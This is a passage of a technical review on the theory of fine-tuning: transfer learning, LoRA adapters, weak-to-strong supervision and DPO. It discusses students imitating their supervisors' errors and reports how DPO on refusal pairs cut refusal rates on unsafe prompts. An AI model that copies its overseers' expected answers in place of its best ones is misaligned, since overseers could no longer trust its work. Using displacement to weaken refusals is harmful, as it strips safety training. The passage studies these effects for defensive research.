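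When it does collapse, the harm can be large. If pretraining had $\nu_1<1$ examples per dimension and the new task is unrelated to the noise, the loss is $1-\nu_1\alpha^2$. For example, if a network pretrained on exactly the right task with half as many examples as dimensions, its loss stays at 0.5, and training from scratch does better once $\nu$ exceeds 0.5.

### Polynomials and small pictures

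Lauditi and colleagues tested the full nonlinear equations on ReLU networks with 20,000 hidden neurons. In one test, they pretrained a network on 1,000 examples of a linear function of 100 inputs, then fine-tuned it on 100 examples of that function's square. Pretraining lowered the loss on the second task. Stronger feature learning during fine-tuning sped up early gains but made the network forget more of the first task. An intermediate strength gave the best balance.

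Pretraining on a harder task did not help with an easier one. The tasks were Hermite polynomials, a standard family in which polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian. A network that first learned a fifth-degree polynomial did no better on a second-degree one than a network trained from scratch, although the alignment between the two tasks' directions was 0.8. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to high-degree components that the network had learned in pretraining and did not need for the easier task.

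In a test of second-degree to third-degree transfer, again at alignment 0.8, richer pretraining helped more when pretraining data were plentiful. When they were scarce, strong feature learning made the network perform worse than one with no pretraining. In the linear model this can happen only at collapse, so it must have another cause in the nonlinear network.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A network pretrained on 10,000 pictures from two classes, then fine-tuned on 200 pictures from two others, had a lower test loss than one trained from scratch at every strength of feature learning tested. The one-neuron equations predicted the loss curves well. With a frozen kernel, the advantage of richer pretraining shrank as the number of fine-tuning pictures grew.

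These are two-class problems, and the networks have one hidden layer. Lauditi and colleagues say the linear model's quantitative predictions are limited mainly by its isotropic inputs. They leave open how features transfer in deeper networks, including how many layers to keep.

### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

The frozen kernel can reuse directions that pretraining amplified, but it cannot learn a new feature. Boursier and Flammarion study a case where fine-tuning must learn one. In the setting described earlier, the target has $m+1$ ReLU neurons with orthogonal unit weight vectors. The network already has $m$ of them, and a spare neuron of tiny size $\epsilon$ must learn the last one.

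The readout trains infinitely faster than the hidden layer, so its weights always fit the data as well as the current features allow. Scaling up a ReLU neuron's input weights has the same effect as scaling up its readout weight. Since the readout is already optimal, the loss has no slope along the length of the neuron's input weight vector, and training can only turn the vector. A neuron whose vector has length $\epsilon$ turns about $1/\epsilon^2$ times as fast as one whose vector has length 1. One factor of $1/\epsilon$ comes from its readout weight, which is of order $1/\epsilon$ and multiplies its gradient. The other comes from the vector's length, because a shorter vector needs a smaller movement to turn by the same angle. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the spare neuron turns 10,000 times as fast as the pretrained ones, which barely move while it turns.

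Boursier and Flammarion prove that the spare neuron converges to the missing feature with high probability if $m$ is large enough, the input dimension $D$ is at least a constant times $m^2$, and the number of examples is at least a constant times $D$. The required number of examples does not grow with $m$. Training from scratch would need at least on the order of $mD$ examples, because it has to determine all the features.

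Before the spare neuron has found its direction, the readout reweights the old features to approximate the missing one as closely as they can. This leaves the neuron only a weak signal, so its search starts with a slow phase that lasts a time proportional to $m$. The condition on $D$ is needed because the dynamics also have wrong end points. In high dimension, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the target features, which keeps the neuron away from these end points.

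The early imitation also limits the benefit of training the readout first and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues showed that this method preserves perfect features. Here the pretrained features are perfect but incomplete, so the first stage ends with the wrong readout weights, and the second stage distorts the old features while correcting those weights.

In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, this recipe distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The two-timescale method left them almost unchanged and reached a much lower test loss, though it took many more passes over the data. Penalizing movement of the hidden weights from their pretrained values worked about equally well. Every method that could change the hidden layer ended with nearly zero training loss, so the damage some of them did to the old features did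 not show up in the training loss.

Boursier and Flammarion report that a network that was actually pretrained behaves similarly in experiments, but the theorem covers only one missing feature. They expect conditions weaker than orthogonality to suffice.

### Low-rank adapters that start too close to the answer

Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, give an example in which better pretraining makes a LoRA adapter slower to train. The target is $\phi(w^*\cdot x)$ with $w^*$ of length one. The pretrained weight vector is $\mu w^*$ with $\mu$ between 0 and 1, so pretraining has found the right direction but not the full length. The adapter adds $c\,r$, where the number $c$ and the unit vector $r$ are trainable. At the start, $c$ is close to zero and $r$ is random, so the overlap $p=r\cdot w^*$ is of order $1/\sqrt D$. Training uses each example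 once, so longer training requires more data.

The linear case $\phi(h)=h$ shows the mechanism. The test error is $(1-\mu)^2+c^2-2(1-\mu)cp$, and for small $c$ and $p$ gradient flow on half of it gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=-c+(1-\mu)\,p,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=(1-\mu)\,c.$$

The size of each quantity limits how fast the other grows, and the remaining error $1-\mu$ multiplies both growth terms. Together they grow at the rate $\frac12\big(\sqrt{1+4(1-\mu)^2}-1\big)$, which is about $(1-\mu)^2$ when $\mu$ is close to 1. Nwemadji and colleagues call the time before $c$ or $p$ becomes comparable to $\mu$ the search phase. To leading order, its length is $\ln D$ divided by twice the growth rate. The table gives values for $D=1{,}000$.

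| Pretrained strength $\mu$ | Error before fine-tuning | Length of search phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 349 |

The model with $\mu=0.9$ stays near its starting error of 0.01 until about $t=349$, by which time the others have reached lower errors. The same plateau appears in Saxe and colleagues' two-layer networks, which take longest to learn weak relationships. The delay comes from the adapter's product form and its tiny starting values. If the whole weight vector were trainable, the linear model would have no search phase, because its error would shrink at the same exponential rate from any start. The error left to remove is small, so in this model "excessive" pretraining makes fine-tuning take more time and data but never gives a worse starting point.

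Other activation functions mostly behave the same way. The search phase lengthens steadily with $\mu$ for sigmoid and erf. For ReLU, it shortens slightly up to $\mu=0.2$ and then lengthens. For Hermite polynomials of odd degree three or higher, Nwemadji and colleagues prove that the coupling between $c$ and $p$ vanishes for at least one intermediate $\mu$, where the search phase does not end on the expected timescale.

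One proposal is to square the labels during the search and restore the original ones afterwards. In the linear case, squared labels are uncorrelated with the model's output, so training moves the adapter to cancel the pretrained component and thereby finds that component's direction. The coupling becomes $-\mu$ instead of $1-\mu$. At $\mu=0.9$ the search phase shrinks from 349 to about 6.5, and the adapter's sign corrects itself once the original labels return.

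They then looked for the effect in a small vision transformer. They saved checkpoints during pretraining on one image dataset and trained adapters, together with a new output layer, on another. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Tasks | Checkpoint | Pretraining task | New task, 20 epochs | New task, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, then clothing | 2 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
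| | 5 | 91.1 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| | 100 | 93.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10, then house numbers | 50 | 73.1 | 27.4 | 40.3 |
| | 100 | 75.3 | 26.5 | 37.5 |
| | 200 | 76.0 | 23.9 | 35.6 |

In both cases, the last checkpoint was best at the old task and worst at the new one. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism. In the theory, the old and new tasks share their direction and the harm is delay, but here the tasks differ. The gap between the best and the last checkpoint did not close between 20 and 100 epochs, and on house numbers it grew. Features that became too specialized to the first dataset would explain this equally well. Nwemadji and colleagues connect their result to reports that language models pretrained on more data can be harder to fine-tune, but they leave a theory of adapters in attention layers for future work.

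Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, take a step in that direction. They solve a model with a single attention head, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. They pretrain it on abundant data, then adapt it to a second task using a rank-one adapter and limited data. In the high-dimensional limit, a finite set of numbers describes both stages. Pretraining affects the adapter only through an effective noise term, which they use to work out the best way to pretrain. They also find a regime in which the test error does not track the quality of the learned representation, so a developer could not tell from the error whether the adapter had found the right direction.

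## Weak-to-strong training in kernel and random-feature models

In the models so far, the labels for fine-tuning came from the target function, with at most random noise added. In weak-to-strong training, they come from a weak teacher model, and the question is whether the strong student can become more accurate than its teacher. This matters for alignment because people may have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check, such as a million lines of complicated code.

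### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. They worked at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling of what it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

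$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%.

Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language-classification tasks, the PGR was above 20% even for the widest gaps between the models and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when the two models were similar in size. The task closest to alignment training was predicting which answer people prefer, using data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On that task, the PGR was usually about 10%.

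When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes within a single pass over the data. Burns and colleagues tested stopping training at the best moment, which they could find only with correct labels. This raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on the reward data.

### Early stopping as a filter

Kernel regression reproduces the rise and fall. Take a student with fixed features that starts at zero and follows gradient flow on unlimited data labelled by the teacher. Its kernel has eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated functions of the input with mean square one. If the teacher's coefficient on the $k$-th eigenfunction is $c_k$ and the eigenvalue is $\lambda_k$, the student's coefficient at time $t$ is

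$$c_k\,(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}),$$

as in linear regression. The test error is the sum of the squared differences between the student's coefficients and the true ones.

Suppose the kernel has two eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the true coefficients are $(1, 0)$. A teacher with coefficients $(1, 0.3)$ has a squared error of 0.09. At training time $t=5$, the student has learned 99% of the first coefficient but only 5% of the second, so its squared error is about 0.0003. If the teacher's error is instead on the first eigenfunction, with coefficients $(1.3, 0)$, the teacher's squared error is still 0.09, but the student copies the error.

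| Training time | Error on the slow direction | Error on the fast direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The entries are the student's squared error. In the right-hand column, the student's coefficient passes through the correct value at about $t=1.5$ on its way from 0 to 1.3, but that time can't be determined from the labels. If the teacher's coefficient were 0.7, the student would approach that value from below and never do better than the teacher.

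The student in this example improves on the teacher, without any extra information, because its kernel learns the true part of the labels faster than the false part. The best stopping time, close to 5 here, depends on the size and position of the teacher's error.

### Random features and the limit on the gain

In the example, we placed the teacher's error by hand. In a random-feature network, which trains only a readout on a fixed random hidden layer, the model itself determines where the error falls. The natural measure of such a network's strength is its width. Medvedev and co-workers showed in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalization occurs even in these networks. Their teacher has limited width and trains on unlimited correct data, so all of its error comes from having too few neurons. Their student is infinitely wide and trains on the teacher's labels with early stopping. They also proved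 that, for a target with mean square one, the student's error cannot fall below the order of the square of the teacher's error.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out when the student reaches this limit. Take a target that consists of a single eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\psi$. A teacher with $m$ neurons can represent roughly the $m$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Let $\nu$ be the eigenvalue at the edge of this range. The teacher's error is then

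$$q=\frac{\nu}{\psi+\nu}.$$

Averaged over the random draw of its features, the teacher reproduces only a fraction $1-q$ of the target, and the squared shortfall is $q^2$. The rest of the error, $q(1-q)$, is interference that depends on which features the teacher drew. Most of it lies along directions with eigenvalues near $\nu$, which the student learns late. A student that stops training early enough therefore avoids the interference but still has the shortfall. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the shortfall accounts for 0.01 and the interference for 0.09, so the student's error can fall to about 0.01. For a target spread over several eigenfunctions, with a share $p_k$ of its squared size on each, the shortfall is at least the square of the teacher's error by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_k p_kq_k^2\ge\big(\sum_k p_kq_k\big)^2$.

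The rates are for ReLU networks with $d$-dimensional inputs on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are polynomials (spherical harmonics) and those of higher degree have smaller eigenvalues. If the target has degree $k_0$ and the teacher has $d^\alpha$ neurons with $\alpha>k_0$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-(\alpha-k_0)}$ and the best student's is of order $d^{-2(\alpha-k_0)}$. For a quadratic target and a teacher with $d^3$ neurons, these errors are of order $1/d$ and $1/d^2$, or roughly 0.01 and 0.0001 when $d=100$. Stopping at any time after the student has learned the target's degree and before it reaches the limit of the teacher's capacity gives an improvement that grows with $d$. If training continues beyond that, the student's error is of the same order as the teacher's.

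Oliveira and Paquette derive these rates by treating the feature values as Gaussian and assuming, without proof, that ReLU features give the same errors in high dimension. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs, the formulas matched the measured errors closely.

The student's gain over the teacher can shrink or disappear when the target has several components. Suppose a degree-four component makes up about $1/d$ of the target's squared size, and the rest has degree two. A teacher with $d^3$ neurons learns the degree-two component but misses the degree-four one, so its error is of order $1/d$. Every student's error is also of order $1/d$, however long it trains, because the teacher's labels contain almost none of the degree-four component. If the teacher has $d^5$ neurons and the degree-four component is much smaller, the teacher learns both components, but the student takes so long to learn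 the degree-four one that it also copies some of the teacher's error. The student's best error is then of order $d^{-5}$, compared with $d^{-3}$ for the teacher and a theoretical limit of $d^{-6}$.

### Finite data and noisy labels

A real teacher also makes mistakes because it has seen too few examples or fitted the noise in them. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* covers this case. The teacher trains on $n$ noisy examples, and the student trains on a separate, finite set that the teacher has labelled. Both use ridge regression, which penalizes the squared readout weights, instead of early stopping. With unlimited data, a penalty of strength $\rho$ multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\rho)$. This separates directions with large and small $\lambda_k$ less sharply than early stopping does. In the two-direction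 example, the best ridge penalty leaves a squared error of 0.0048, compared with 0.0003 for early stopping at $t=5$.

The analysis assumes that the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients fall off as powers of their rank, and derives how fast the error falls as $n$ grows. A model that effectively fits the $n^z$ leading directions picks up noise of order $1/n$ in each, for a total of $n^{z-1}$. It also misses the part of the target in the other directions. Suppose this missed part adds an error of order $n^{-2z}$, and the teacher and student are both very wide. The two errors balance at $z=1/3$, where each is of order $n^{-2/3}$. A teacher with far too weak a penalty might have $z=1$, so its error does not fall as it gets more data. A student trained only on this teacher's labels can still achieve $n^{-2/3}$, if it has at least as many examples as the teacher had and a strong enough penalty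 to fit only $n^{1/3}$ directions.

If the teacher's penalty and width were already well chosen, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the teacher's, because the best possible rate is the same for both. In general, the student's error can fall faster only if the teacher effectively fits more directions than the student does. A student with unlimited examples must even be a narrower network than a noisy teacher to correct the teacher's errors. The words "weak" and "strong" fit this case badly, because the teacher overfits and a more constrained student corrects this.

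A wider student can also improve the rate, even when the teacher trained on noise-free labels, by reducing the error the teacher makes because it has too few features. This requires a sufficiently smooth target and suitable numbers of examples and features. The ridge penalty matters in both cases. Ildiz and co-workers had found that in linear regression without a ridge penalty, training on a teacher's labels can reduce the error but not improve its rate.

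In simulations with 20,000 dimensions and 25 repetitions, the predicted rates agreed well with the measured errors. But the accompanying theorem covers only some of the regimes in which the student's rate improves, because its margin of error can be larger than the student's error.

### Fitting every wrong label

Early stopping and ridge penalties work by keeping the student from fitting its labels exactly. Wu and Sahai studied students that fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. In their model, the inputs vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along very many others, and both teacher and student choose the smallest weights that fit their training labels. They proved that, depending on the problem's dimensions, the student either generalizes, which is an instance of benign overfitting, or does no better than random guessing.

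A small calculation shows how a student can fit its teacher's errors and still be more accurate than the teacher. Suppose one input coordinate equals the true label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the other 10,000 coordinates hold random noise with a total squared length of 100. The student trains on 100 examples, 20 of which the teacher has mislabelled at random. The smallest weights that fit all 100 labels put 0.3 on the informative coordinate and use each example's noise to fit the rest of its label. On a new input, the informative coordinate contributes $\pm0.3$ with the correct sign. The noise coordinates contribute a random amount of typical size 0.085, because the new noise vector is almost perpendicular to those in the training data. The student is wrong on about one input in 4,000, compared with one in five for the teacher.

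The calculation assumes the mistakes are random. If the 20 mislabelled examples shared some feature of their own, the student could easily fit them using that feature and would then repeat the mistakes on new inputs.

### Disagreement as a guarantee

Charikar and co-workers related the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far it ends up from the labels it trained on. The argument for squared loss is geometric. Suppose that the functions the student can compute form a convex set, that the target function is one of them, and that training finds the one closest to the teacher's labels. Then

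$$\lVert f_{\text{student}}-f^*\rVert^2\le\lVert f_{\text{teacher}}-f^*\rVert^2-\lVert f_{\text{student}}-f_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2,$$

because the lines from the student to the teacher and to the target meet at a right angle or wider. If the teacher's squared error is 0.09 and the two models disagree by 0.05, the student's squared error is at most 0.04.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended this to a broader class of losses, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for losses that compare output distributions. For classification, the same paper derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error, which imply that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated and that the student must not train for too long on the teacher's labels.

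A developer could measure the disagreement without correct labels, which would make the inequality very useful for supervising a model on tasks that people cannot check. But the guarantee fails if the student cannot represent the target function. Suppose the student in the two-direction example can use only the second eigenfunction. Trained on the labels of the teacher with coefficients $(1,0.3)$, it ends at $(0,0.3)$. It disagrees with the teacher by 1, and its squared error is 1.09, compared with the teacher's 0.09. Without correct labels, a developer could not easily tell this disagreement from the kind that reduces error. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) also note in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that frameworks of this type typically do not show that gradient training reaches the required solution.

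### Learning what the teacher could not represent

All of these students have fixed features or fit within an abstract class of functions. In the model of Oh and colleagues, the teacher is linear and the student is a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features. Each input has two patches with signals that depend on the class and one patch of noise. The signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with a positive or negative sign for the same class, so the linear teacher cannot use it, but the student can devote different neurons to the two signs.

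The teacher is almost always right on inputs with an easy signal and does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. Some inputs contain one signal of each kind. The teacher labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from them. The student can then classify inputs that contain only hard signals.

The outcome depends on the number $n$ of examples that the teacher labels for the student. With limited data, the student fits all its labels, and whether it generalizes depends on

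$$\frac{n\,p^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ is the size of the hard signal, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $d$ is the patch dimension. Above one constant the student is nearly perfect on new inputs. Below another, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals, while the teacher's is about 0.5 times that share. With abundant data, Oh and colleagues prove that there is an early stopping time at which the student predicts the true label even for the training examples that the teacher mislabelled.

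They tested the three cases with a teacher that was right 85.1% of the time. With 75 examples, where the ratio above is about 0.5, the student's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's. With 2,000 examples (a ratio of about 13.5), the student surpassed the teacher. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early on, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels. The theorem does not cover this late decline.

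A test on modified pictures of handwritten digits gave a similar but much weaker pattern. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The standard deviation of the student's accuracy over the five runs was between 1.2 and 4 points, so the rise and fall may be partly due to chance.

### Supervisors whose errors are easy to learn

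The proofs that the student outperforms its teacher rely on the teacher's errors differing in some way from the true part of the labels. In these proofs, the errors lie along slowly learned directions, vary at random between examples, or affect only inputs without an easy signal. Human errors may have none of these properties. For example, people who label a model's answers may consistently prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. This preference is a simple rule, and a model pretrained on human writing probably already has a feature for confidence. In the spectral model, a student copies 5% of the error by $t=5$ if the eigenvalue is 0.01, 39% if it is 0.1 and 99% if it is 1. Pretraining that amplifies the features needed to predict human judgments would move human errors towards the top of this range.

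Burns and colleagues also discuss the danger that a student able to predict its supervisor's answers might learn to give those instead of its own best answers. In their experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Preliminary tests with artificial errors suggested that students generalize better when the errors are harder to imitate.

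This result is only limited reassurance about human supervision. The students' pretraining did not teach them to imitate small language models, but pretraining on human text does teach models to predict what people write. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that future models may imitate their supervisors more readily, and that their own results may be too optimistic. They also note that the pretraining text probably contained versions of some of the test questions. To rule this out in one case, they used image models that had never trained on class labels. The teacher was an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42% respectively. This experiment removes the leak, but the errors in the teacher's labels still come from a neural network rather than a person.

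The student's strength also has a different source in the experiments. A random-feature student is strong because it is wide, and its only advantage over chance is that its kernel favours simple functions. The large language models were strong because pretraining had given them features suited to the task. In the spectral model, such features would correspond to a large eigenvalue along the correct answer, like the spike that pretraining adds to the kernel of a wide network. Two findings fit this account. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to generate text from the reward dataset, without showing it which answers people preferred, and the PGR rose by 10 to 20 points. The students also did better with larger teachers, which make fewer errors for a filter to remove.

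A third finding does not fit any fixed-feature model. On a subset of the language tasks, a readout trained with correct labels on the student's pretrained features was 72% accurate, and full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the weak labels and then trained a readout with correct ones, accuracy was 78%. The weak labels had therefore improved the features, even though they also taught the student some of the teacher's mistakes. In Oh and colleagues' model, the student learns features from flawed labels but starts from small random weights. None of these theories starts the student from pretrained features, and none covers a teacher and student that share their starting weights, in which case traits can pass between them through unrelated data.

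As one remedy, Burns and colleagues replaced each training label with a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's prediction rose to as much as 75% during training. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced how often the student copied the teacher's mistakes. The method should help if the student's early predictions are mostly right, but it would reinforce any error that the student learns quickly, and filtering fails in that case too.

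Ordinary regularization helped much less than the theories suggest. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA and training the readout first, and in preliminary tests none of them beat plain fine-tuning. They suspect that regularization matters more when the student can fit the weak labels well, which their students had difficulty doing. Early stopping did help. On the language tasks, using the weak labels to decide when to stop raised the PGR by about 5 points, a third of the gain possible when using correct labels.

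## Preference optimization in softmax models with fixed features

Weak-to-strong training supplies an answer for every prompt, though some may be wrong, whereas preference data contain only comparisons between two responses. The preference loss can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as an example at the beginning showed. Whether this happens depends on the model's features.

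### How DPO turns a reward into a loss

For a single prompt, the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback is the policy $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ equals the reference model and grows as $p$ moves away from it. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

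$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the sum equal to one. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

Nobody can calculate $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) avoids calculating $Z$ by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Replacing $p^*$ with the model being trained gives the reward formula behind the loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ given at the beginning, and the $Z$ term cancels in that loss.

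Now let the score of response $y$ be $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, with fixed features $\phi$. The difference between two log-probabilities is then the difference between two scores. Write $\delta=\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)$, and let $w$ be the change in $\theta$ since the start of training, with the starting model as reference. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with margin $m=\beta\,w\cdot\delta$, and gradient flow gives

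$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta.$$

Every update points along $\delta$, so any feature that the two responses share has no effect on training. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. The log-probability of any response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\log p(y)}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi\big)\cdot\delta,\qquad \bar\phi=\sum_{y'}p(y')\,\phi(y').$$

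A response gains probability if it lies further along $\delta$ than the model's average response. The preferred response always lies further along $\delta$ than the rejected one, but not necessarily further than the average.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with equal probabilities. The preferred response has features $(1,0)$ and the rejected one has $(1,1)$. The third, which appears in no preference pair, has $(0,-1)$. The feature difference between the preferred and rejected responses is $\delta=(0,-1)$. With $\beta=1$, a gradient step of size 2 sets $w=\delta$, so the scores become 0, −1 and 1 and the probabilities become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the preferred response becomes less likely.

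The weights stay on the line $w=m\,\delta$ throughout training, and the margin $m$ follows $dm/dt=1/(1+e^m)$, so it reaches the value $m$ at time $t=m+e^m-1$.

| Margin | Time | Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.313 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.950 |

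In this example, the preferred response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to $p(y^-)-p(\text{third})$. This rate is zero at the start, and the log-probability falls once the third response becomes more likely than the rejected one. If the rejected response had started as the most likely of the three, the preferred response's probability would have risen at first.

The example resembles safety training if the first feature marks refusals and the second measures how apologetic a response is. The preferred response is then a plain refusal, the rejected one is an apologetic refusal, and the third is a brisk answer to a harmful request. Both responses in the pair are refusals, so the refusal feature cancels. Training therefore only teaches the model to be less apologetic, and the harmful answer is the least apologetic of the three.

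A separate reward model that uses the same features and trains on the same pair would not help. It also learns a multiple of $\delta$ and gives the third response the highest reward. Reweighting the reference policy by that reward produces the same probabilities as DPO. In this setting, the failure comes from generalizing one comparison to a response that was not part of it.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

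*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The simplest experiment trained a model on one-token answers to a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten choices of prompt.

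| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

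In the catastrophic cases, the two answers mean nearly the same thing, as in the example with two refusals. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or the supervised stage before DPO. But these runs used one example each, and displacement also appeared in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

To explain the results, Razin and colleagues treat the last hidden vector $h$ of the prompt as a set of free parameters, and train it together with an output vector $W_y$ for each token. The score of token $y$ is $W_y\cdot h$. For a single pair of one-token responses, their theorem can be written as

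$$\frac{d\log p(y^+)}{dt}=c\Big[(W_{y^+}-\bar W)\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})+\big(1-p(y^+)+p(y^-)\big)\lVert h\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $c$ is positive and $\bar W$ is the average output vector, weighted by the token probabilities. The first term comes from training the hidden vector. It is the fixed-feature formula with output vectors as features, and it can be negative. The second term comes from training the output vectors and is never negative. The preferred token therefore loses probability only if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second. The tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors point furthest along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. If "No" and "Never" have similar output vectors, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement.

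For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues turn this part of the theory into a score that a developer can compute before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^- -\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. The theorem has a separate coefficient for every pair of token positions, and the score sets all of these to one because most of them were positive in the models tested. To check the prediction, they ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost probability, and in the groups with low scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work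 had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

The refusal experiment shows that displacement can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt with a model that already refused most of them, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall, as did adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, but the supervised loss raised refusal rates less.

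The training data contained no examples that favoured compliance, so a developer who looked only at the labels would have had no reason to expect this result. The theory identified the harmful pairs in advance, but it does not predict how much refusal rates will fall, because it describes only the rate of change at one moment in training. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic.

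### What has to stay fixed

In a softmax model, "fixed features" can mean that either the output vectors or the hidden vector is fixed. In the three-response example, the output vectors are fixed and the hidden vector is trained. If the hidden vector is fixed and the output vectors are trained instead, the first term in the theorem disappears, and Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can never lose probability. Starting from three equally likely tokens, this training raises the preferred token's probability to 0.507 by the time the margin reaches 1, where the loss is again 0.313.

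When the hidden vector and the output vectors both train, the outcome depends on their relative sizes. In the three-response example, suppose the hidden vector starts at zero and both train at the same rate. The probability of the preferred response falls only to 0.32, then recovers to 0.36 when the margin reaches 3. With output vectors three times as long, it is 0.07 at the same margin, close to the 0.047 of the fixed model. In this model, a preferred response loses much of its probability only if training acts mainly through the hidden vector.

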